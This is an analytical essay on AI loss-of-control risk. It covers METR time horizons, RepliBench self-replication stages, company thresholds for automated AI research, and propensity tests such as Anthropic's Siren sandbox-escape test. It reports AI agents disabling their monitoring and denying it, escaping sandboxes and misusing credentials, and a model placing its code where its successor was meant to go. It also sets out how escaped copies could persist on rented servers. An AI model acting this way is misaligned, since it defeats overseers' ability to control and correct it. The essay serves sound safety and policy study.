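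A 50% success rate is also an odd standard for loss of control. A model that has to keep its copies running for months must be much more reliable. If β is 1, a horizon of 27 hours means an 80% chance of success on tasks of about seven hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Escaping could require much less reliability, because a developer may run a model millions of times and one success could be enough. A model that escaped in one attempt out of 1,000 would look incapable on METR's chart, but it could be dangerous if the 999 failures went unnoticed.

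Statisticians and bloggers have tested how reliable METR's time horizon estimates are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. The AI systems found 30-minute tasks hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that progress can be uneven even when the line on METR's chart is steady.

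The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in the human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. If the same error affected the 27-hour figure, the true horizon could be between about 12 and 62 hours.

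METR's measurements are therefore better evidence of a trend than of any particular level. A developer that set a threshold at, say, 40 hours could not be confident which side of it a model was on, and with a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have little time to find out.

Models perform less well outside well-specified tasks. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

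This weakness probably affects replication more than escape. Staying undetected on rented computers involves judgment about whom to trust, what work to take on and when to move. Copying a file past a network's defenses is a software problem with a checkable result, and models have improved fastest at tasks of that kind.

### RepliBench and later replication tests

The most detailed public test of replication is RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in April 2025. It breaks replication into four stages: obtaining resources, exfiltrating the model's weights, installing them on new computers and persisting there for a long time. The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families. AISI ran them in a sealed environment and, where possible, simulated services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

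AISI tested five leading models of the time and concluded that they did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. The models could start cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use and to set up copies that would last. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine.

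The model got credit in those scores if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would score about 65% by this measure. This scoring makes sense for a model that can keep trying unobserved, but it overstates the danger if the first failed attempt raises an alarm.

RepliBench provides much stronger evidence that a model cannot replicate than that it can. If a model cannot do a necessary stage, it probably cannot replicate, and a developer can use that as evidence of safety. But success at each stage separately does not prove that a model can complete the whole sequence. If a model had a 60% chance at each of the four stages and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

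In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. AISI noted that several of the necessary abilities were improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had not yet found models attempting to replicate spontaneously.

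The five top models in that update were from the third quarter of 2025, and no later replication results of comparable detail seem to be public. If METR's trend held, time horizons have since grown more than tenfold, so we can't assume that models still fail where they failed in 2025. The early models AISI tested could exfiltrate weights only under simple security, whereas GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The earlier results are therefore no longer reassuring, at least for the exfiltration stage.

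There is less evidence about whether a model could keep running after it escaped. If a server powerful enough to run the model costs $20 an hour, each copy has to earn about $14,400 a month to cover the rent. Copies that are shut down would also have to be replaced. If providers and investigators found half of the copies each month, each survivor would have to start one new copy a month to keep the number steady. If they found 90%, each survivor would have to start nine. Stolen computing power would remove the rent but create more victims who could help investigators. Evaluators can use a simulated cloud provider to test whether a model can open an account, but not to measure how well real providers would search for it.

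### What the evasion clause would cover

A model can be autonomous without evading anyone's control. Autonomy still matters legally because most of the ways a model could cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage require it to act for a long time without help. The crime clause requires autonomy almost by definition, since a model that needs constant guidance cannot commit a serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

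Autonomy is also commercially valuable, because customers pay for agents that can do a day's work without interrupting anyone. A threshold for autonomy alone would therefore restrict the most useful models along with the most dangerous. Commercial models can reach such a threshold quickly. Anthropic set a checkpoint of two to eight hours in 2024, and two years later the best public models had a horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks. OpenAI's 2023 rules barred the release of any model that could do open-ended machine-learning work on production code unless safeguards lowered its score, yet coding agents now do that kind of work commercially.

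A threshold that combined autonomy with access would be more useful than one based on autonomy alone. An agent that can work for 27 hours inside a sealed test machine is much less worrying than one that can work for three hours with permission to change its own monitoring. Developers already know which permissions they have granted, and they can revoke them more easily than they can remove skills.

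Self-exfiltration is the clearest case of evasion. It satisfies the functional reading of the clause because the developer can no longer stop the copy by turning off its own servers. It also satisfies the purposive reading if the model copied itself to get beyond the developer's reach. But an inert copy on a storage server injures nobody, so it would not meet the definition's separate requirement of harm.

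A lawyer might argue that the escape itself could cause a billion-dollar loss. The acts count intangible property, and the weights of a frontier model may be a developer's most valuable trade secret, which would lose much of its value if the copy became public. The developer would reply that it still has the weights and has lost only exclusive control of them. It would be strange for a public safety law to depend on the developer's own commercial loss, but the text does not clearly exclude that result. In most cases, though, the developer will have to estimate what an escaped copy would do next, which a test of exfiltration does not measure.

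Self-replication can make the harm larger and longer-lasting, because after one copy is shut down, the others can keep doing damage while people search for them. The clause covers replication only if it puts the model out of its developer's or user's control, so it matters whether the copying was permitted. If a company tells an agent to run 20 copies of an open-weight model and the agent secretly runs 200, the 180 extra copies have arguably evaded the company's control, even if the company could shut them all down once it found them.

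A model can also evade control without its weights leaving the developer. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October were doing routine work inside the company. A more capable model might run a hidden copy of itself disguised as an ordinary job, or plant a flaw in the software that monitors it. The developer would own every machine involved and could shut them down at any time, but it would not know that it needed to.

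A model that evades control from inside its developer's systems has advantages over one that escapes to rented servers. It doesn't have to rent servers or pass identity checks, it has access to some of the best computers in the world, and it may be able to reach the training code for its successor. The ability to survive outside those systems could therefore be irrelevant to the most damaging kind of evasion.

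The changes to the frameworks therefore look less like a simple retreat. A threshold for replication on rented hardware would not cover a hidden copy in the developer's own data center, while Google DeepMind's misalignment thresholds at least cover a model that works against its overseers. Anthropic's threshold for catastrophic sabotage does not require the model to leave the developer's systems either. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a research category called "undermining safeguards", which includes deception and planting vulnerabilities in safeguards code. If OpenAI finds such an ability or propensity in a model that is also High or Critical in a tracked category, its safeguards case must hold up against it. The framework lists no such requirement for models below those levels.

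## Thresholds for automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of improving AI systems. When the improved systems then do the next round of research, this is called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Developers already use AI agents every day to work on the code that trains the next model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for automated research, and in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its own.

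### What each company measures

The "AI self-improvement" category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. As a sign of this, OpenAI would accept either an agent that is a "superhuman research-scientist" or a generation of progress (such as from o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

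Anthropic has a single threshold, which can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate. The normal rate is the pace without significant help from AI, including the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

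Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling each year's gain, because gains in AI multiply. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only tripled, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. METR (2026) cites, with great caution, self-reported productivity gains of about twofold and about fourfold, but neither figure would prove that progress had doubled.

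The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two critical levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost. The current version, from April 2026, still has critical levels for this research.

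| Level | Comparison with people | Pace of progress | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An engineer-assistant for every researcher | | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Better than human research scientists | Five times that of 2024, for several months | Stop development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| Anthropic | Able to replace all its researchers and research engineers | Twice the rate without AI | Stronger security, monitoring, alignment tests and published risk reports |
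| Google DeepMind, acceleration | | Substantially faster than in the past | A safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Able to replace any Google team that improves AI | | A safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety-case reviews to internal use because a model that does AI research can be dangerous before any customer has access to it.

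If AI doubled the pace of progress, that would meet Anthropic's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's acceleration level, but it would be far below OpenAI's Critical pace. OpenAI's pace test also confirms the danger late. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress but might still be waiting to see whether the pace would last. Anthropic avoids this delay by counting progress it expects.

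Outside critics object mainly that the companies apply the tests themselves. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5. It adds that OpenAI has never defined what counts as a superhuman research scientist or which safeguards would be adequate at the Critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, likewise finds that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

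### Which thresholds the companies have reached

Of the three companies, only Anthropic appears to have announced that it has reached one of these thresholds. In a February 2026 report that METR (2026) reviewed, it still argued that its models posed a very low catastrophic risk through automated research. In its public risk report in August, it called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

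METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

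On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's basis for this decision as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the new model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. Part of the test concerns the company's rate of progress, so Anthropic could meet the capability threshold without having a model that it thought had the capability.

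In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reported that it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This sounds close to the assistant in the High level, but OpenAI did not say in the post whether any model had reached that level. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

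After the August report, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* predicted that a company whose model crossed a threshold without seeming dangerous would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did neither in November. However, the measures its policy lists for this threshold involve security, monitoring and disclosure rather than a pause. Besides logging its development work, Anthropic plans ambitious research into protection against the best-resourced attackers. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but will not promise to follow them alone. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

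A commitment to restrict one model may not slow research much. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analyzed. But researchers gave 17% more to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. Anthropic now treats the speed of research as a separate policy question and plans a framework for it by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

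### How much research AI systems do

OpenAI's second post titled *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

According to the September post, OpenAI made its earlier estimates by having an AI classifier judge from agents' sessions whether each task had succeeded, leaving out sessions where the outcome was uncertain. It sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The November comparison uses an updated method but still sorts tasks by estimated human effort, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI's estimates come from everyday work, whereas METR times professionals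 on fixed tasks.

The rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate, which OpenAI acknowledges may have changed. Suppose agents complete 70% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones. If the share of routine tasks rose from 6% to 52%, the overall rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large change in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

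Agents are also much better at some research tasks than others. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. In the September figures, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November post still criticized agents' research judgment. They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

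Anthropic's closest figure is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led, which rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

The two companies' figures can't be compared directly. OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks that researchers gave to agents, so it does not mean that agents do nearly half of OpenAI's research. Anthropic's 26% covers its research work more broadly, but it includes work done under human supervision. Both figures rose quickly, though, and probably reflect a real change in how the companies work.

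### From faster research to a catastrophe

The fear behind the thresholds is that one development will lead to the next:

1. AI systems do more of the research, and models improve faster.
2. People review less of the work.
3. AI systems build successors that people cannot properly check.
4. One of these successors evades control.
5. It causes mass casualties or enormous damage.

There is fairly good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other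 ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the estimate was 1.4.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The study had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index also covers well-specified tasks, so research with vaguer goals may not have sped up as much.

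Human review becomes more of an obstacle as the rest of the research gets faster. Suppose people do a share h of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest a times faster. If the steps have to follow one another, the whole process speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

If people keep 20% of the work and AI does the other 80% ten times faster, research goes about 3.6 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed five times, the pace OpenAI classes as Critical. If people keep only 5%, the same AI makes research almost seven times faster. A company racing its competitors therefore has a strong incentive to cut back on human review, even if it considers review useful.

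OpenAI's figures suggest that reviewers are already under pressure. In October, the company's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking that work would have less than three minutes for each hour of it. Some of the work, such as watching a training run, needs little checking. The average measures how long agents ran, so it is only indirect evidence that people review less.

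AI could also help with the checking. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher can work on safety as well as capabilities, and its records of safety and alignment work grew by 77% between January and September. Whether checking keeps up probably depends on how easy the results are to check. In October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mathematicians can use software to verify a formal proof, but no equivalent program can verify that a new model will behave well in every situation.

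There is much less evidence for successors that people cannot check. A predecessor might pass on a flaw by accident, for example by writing a faulty test that rewards the wrong behavior, or it might do so deliberately. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems used inside major AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether they are safe. The test in which a model inserted its code where its replacement was meant to go makes deliberate interference more plausible, but there is no public evidence that a model has sabotaged its successor's training in real use.

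Faster research could make successor models harder to check, even without sabotage. If a generation of models normally takes six months, working at five times the pace would shorten that to about five weeks. A six-week safety test would then finish after the next model was ready. The company could test fewer things, test later or slow down. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. That was a response to an incident, though, and a routine delay would be harder to justify in a race.

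AI agents have already evaded control on a small scale. The two agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring in October were doing ordinary coding work inside the company, and automated research will involve far more work of that kind. In November, California's attorney general announced that the state had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments, EconoTimes reported. None of these incidents depended on a successor that people could not check, so they are evidence that agents can get around controls, but not that automated research makes this more common. They also have not caused harm on the scale that the laws describe.

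Progress might slow before most of this happens, for example because experiments need more computing power than a company can buy. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this finding is.

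### How the thresholds relate to the evasion clause

The thresholds for automated research measure skill or speed, not harmful conduct. A company could meet Anthropic's threshold by automating all of its research with models that follow every instruction and never evade control. A model that is mediocre at research could still disable its own monitoring. Automated research may make loss of control more likely, and it is also relevant to the other clauses of the legal definition. According to Anthropic's policy, it could make all the other threats the policy covers, including biological weapons, develop very quickly.

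A risk is generally foreseeable if someone could have anticipated the kind of harm, even if not its exact course, and developers have described this kind of harm themselves. OpenAI admitted in September that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, at about the same time, the company's chief scientist described the dangers of accelerating progress and called for companies to slow down voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), treats losing control of a model as a real possibility that depends partly on how carefully its developer trains it. These warnings would make it hard for a developer to argue that nobody foresaw the harm.

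A developer would have a better argument that no particular model poses a material risk. If the catastrophe is three model generations away, the developer can say that it will test each successor before using it and stop if anything looks wrong. That is reasonable as long as people can still check the successors. The thresholds exist for the case in which they can't, and a promise to check later then gives little assurance. A developer that relies on this argument should at least be able to explain how it would know that its checks had stopped working.

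The model that did the research and the model that escapes may be different. The statutory wording allows for this because it refers to a developer's work on "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model", not "the" model, that evades control. A developer that uses one model to build another could therefore contribute to the catastrophe through its "use" of the first.

Whether that contribution is material depends on what the earlier model did. The link is strong if the model wrote the faulty test that taught its successor to deceive people, as it is for the maker of a defective aircraft part. Merely helping the successor arrive a year sooner is a weak link, because the company's chips and office space also sped up development. After several generations, investigators might struggle to tell these cases apart. Anthropic's planned development logs could help, provided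 that the AI systems under investigation could not alter them.

If the final model's escape counts as the single incident, it does not matter that people gave up reviewing the work over several years. But a company could also lose control passively, without an escape, if its staff approved so many AI decisions without understanding them that nobody was really steering the research any more. Any harm might then come from thousands of ordinary decisions rather than a single incident.

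California requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, an interval that also suits a slower pace of research. The three months between summaries would contain six months of normal progress at twice the old pace, and 15 months at OpenAI's Critical pace.

### When someone misuses automated research

A spy might steal a model to automate research in another country. In that case, the motive and the target are human, and the developer can prepare for the theft as it would for any other. When Google DeepMind announced the 2025 version of its framework, it separated the misuse of models that can accelerate AI research from the risks of "undirected action" by those models. It linked the risks of undirected action to the models' likely use in developing and deploying AI. The April 2026 version groups machine-learning research with misalignment, in a different section from misuse.

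Anthropic puts both cases under one threshold but recommends different measures for each. For theft, it recommends security that could withstand attackers backed by a leading state. For models acting by themselves, it recommends restricting and monitoring them, reviewing their code and looking for evidence that they tend to deceive people. It also warns that AI systems may be doing much of the research behind its risk assessments by the time the threshold is reached, so it wants reviewers to consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

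OpenAI's main response at its High level is stronger security, which addresses the threat from spies better than the threat from the model itself. Security can make it harder for an agent to copy its weights to an outside server, but it does little about flaws that an agent introduces into training code it is authorized to change.

A misuser may also have permission to use the model. For example, a company's chief executive could order its automated researchers to build a system that would help him seize power. If the models obey, they do not evade their developer's control, so the evasion clause does not apply, though the weapons or crime clause might. Anthropic's recommendation that restrictions should cover even the chief executive addresses this danger, which is almost the opposite of evasion because the models are too obedient.

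A government could steal a model, use it to build a stronger one and then be unable to stop the new model from spreading. The government would have misused the stolen model, but nobody would have intended the resulting harm. If training the new model took more than 10^26 operations, the government could count as "its frontier developer" under the California definition, unless a court decided that the act does not apply to foreign states. The original developer's responsibility would depend on whether its storage of the stolen model materially contributed to the disaster the new model caused.

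## Tests of whether a model would act against its developer

A model that can copy itself to a rented server, or plant a flaw in its successor's training code, causes no loss of control as long as it follows instructions. Whether it causes one depends on its propensities, meaning how likely it is to do what it is able to do. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI each include some judgment of propensity in their safety policies.

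### What takes the place of a motive

When there is no human attacker, the model's propensity to act against instructions replaces the attacker's motive as a factor in the risk. In the risk formula for a model that escapes by itself, q represents this propensity.

A model can be prone to act against its developer without wanting to. In the summer of 2026, Claude models got into real computer systems without authorization during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security and two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with the second fault may have nothing against its developer and break a rule because it obstructs the task.

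Training can produce such faults by accident. If graders reward an agent for finished work and rarely notice how the agent did it, training reinforces shortcuts, including forbidden ones. Developers try to train against this. According to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI uses another language model to judge how severe an undesirable behavior is, and lowers the reward to match. A model may still learn to avoid only the behavior that the judge detects.

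Someone could also deliberately train a model to betray its developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses this "deliberately engineered misalignment" separately and rates the risk as low. In that case there is a human culprit, who may have left the company long before the model acts.

### Google DeepMind's level for stealth

Google DeepMind's current framework has two similar lists of what reviewers may consider before releasing a dangerous model, one for misuse and one for misalignment. The misuse list includes how often people have tried to misuse comparable models. The matching entry for misalignment adds the model's own propensity for misaligned behavior.

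Google DeepMind's main level for misalignment is called "Stealth and Situational Awareness". Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use details of the setting in which a model is running. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This is a "tracked" level, a tier for significant but not severe harm that the company added below its critical levels in April 2026. In the September 2025 version of its framework, the company called its misalignment levels exploratory and gave no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

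Google DeepMind now has such criteria. It can release a model that has reached the stealth level if safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or if the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that a material risk would require. In either case, it must also judge its security adequate. The company could therefore release a model without additional safeguards against misalignment because it had concluded that the model was very unlikely to have those propensities. The same test applies to high-risk uses inside the company, but not to further development.

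At the critical levels for automated research, evidence that a model tends to behave well is only one consideration in deciding whether the safeguards suffice. It makes sense to be stricter at these levels, because misjudging a very capable model's tendencies would do more harm.

*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, presents tests of two abilities relevant to scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developer's. The paper argues that a model that fails the tests very likely couldn't scheme successfully in real use, and it made this case for the Gemini models of its time. The developer doesn't need to know what such a model tends to do.

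The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to act against its developer is easier to defend than the argument that it is safe because it behaves well, but the first argument stops holding as models improve. It also assumes that models do their best on the tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance even in its chapter on weapons.

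### Anthropic's sabotage assessments

Anthropic's *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) introduced the term "sabotage risk" for misaligned autonomous actions that "contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The wording is close to the states' "materially contribute", although Anthropic wrote it before California's law took effect. For Claude Opus 4, the company found the risk very low but "not completely negligible". It based this finding partly on the model's propensity, as seen in its behavior, and partly on its abilities and the safeguards around it.

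Risk reports became a regular part of Anthropic's policy in version 3, from February 2026, which dropped the earlier commitment to pause if safeguards fell short. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. A risk report allows the company to concede that a model has such capabilities and argue that it is unlikely to do harm. The company may now face similar pressure to find that its models are well behaved.

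In its report covering Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic examined pathways that included sabotaging research at other large AI developers and decisions in major governments. The August 2026 report, which mainly covers Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, breaks its argument into claims and gives a degree of confidence for each.

| Anthropic's claim in August 2026 | Degree of confidence or risk |
|---|---|
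| The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Known misalignment will cause harm | Low expected harm |
| A severe misalignment affects the models' behavior in general and Anthropic has missed it | Very unlikely |
| A severe misalignment appears only in some contexts and Anthropic has missed it | Low expected harm |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
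| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from a general misalignment that Anthropic had missed | Somewhat likely |

The argument depends mostly on the claim that Anthropic has not missed a severe, general misalignment, because the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to work if it has. The company supports that claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. The experiments and the training review each support only the conclusion that a missed misalignment is "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion that it is "very unlikely" depends on the combined evidence.

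Combining the four kinds of evidence adds less if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose each would fail to reveal a badly misaligned model one time in five. If the failures are independent, all four would occur together one time in 625, but the rate is much closer to one in five if a model that passes one check undetected usually passes the rest. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, listing among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also warns that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

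Anthropic's risk ratings have changed less than its models' behavior in tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a test in which Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage attempts at twice the rate of its predecessors, mostly covertly. Anthropic still rated the model's overall risk as very low, though higher than before, and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. For Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) first gave the rating as "low" in the summary of its safety report, then corrected it in June to "very low" to match the rest of the document.

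The "very low" rating may have been right in each case, because a model can misbehave more often and still be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But an outsider can't tell from the rating how much more sabotage would have changed it.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, which makes the Grok models, tried something more definite. The framework that xAI (2025) published in August of that year covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. For misalignment, the company would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate on a benchmark called MASK was "less than 1 out of 2", in the words that *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical blog post, quotes from the framework.

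MASK tests whether a model reports what it believes. Researchers ask a question neutrally to find out the model's belief, then pressure it to answer differently, for example by giving it the role of a company spokesman. An answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief, even if the belief is wrong, so the score measures the model's propensity to lie rather than its knowledge.

A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In the model's safety report, which *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes, xAI argued that the model had weaker dual-use capabilities (those that can serve both good and harmful ends) than Grok 4. It added that it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant, so the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher reports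 that a later release, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

The argument from weaker capabilities has some merit, because a model that can do less harm can safely be somewhat less honest. But the limit, as critics quote it, made no exception for weaker models. The argument from coding is harder to accept. Gallagher points out that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with agents, and a coding agent can change files and run programs, which a chatbot can't. The person supervising it also relies on its reports as a main source of information about its work. An agent that removes its monitor and then denies it, as one of OpenAI's did in October 2026, is much more dangerous than a chatbot that lies about a historical date.

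The limit was also poorly matched to the danger. Deception is one way to defeat oversight, so the critical post goes a little too far in arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. But a model could score 5% on MASK and still copy its weights to another server without lying. A limit of one lie in two would also permit a model so unreliable that no supervisor could use its reports.

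xAI has since revised its framework. In the December 2025 version, xAI (2025) stated that the framework complied with California's act and covered catastrophic risk as the act defines it, along with other loss-of-control risks. In the introduction to the June 2026 version, xAI (2026) emphasized malicious use and attempts to get around safeguards. The company still tested Grok 4.20 for lying with a modified form of MASK in April 2026.

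### Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but describes Anthropic's decisions about small increases in risk as "a function of vibes". Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

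The most specific evidence on whether a model would act against its developer comes from tests with a weakened sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

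*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, Anthropic's test of whether a model will escape its sandbox. Researchers give the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and place something that would help outside it, such as a file, a password or a simulated internet service. The instructions may sound urgent or ask the model to search for something, but they never tell it to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside. A secure outer sandbox keeps the model away from real systems.

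*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news story, reports that the test has 26 weakened environments and more than 1,700 scenarios, and that the models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products. It also explains how Anthropic distinguishes between trying to reach outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable justification.

The reported rate depends heavily on what is counted. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models reached outside their sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The Chinese story gives misuse rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Pogorelec's figures of 3.1% and 39% are somewhat higher than the corresponding misuse rates, so they probably count all use of outside resources, justified or not.

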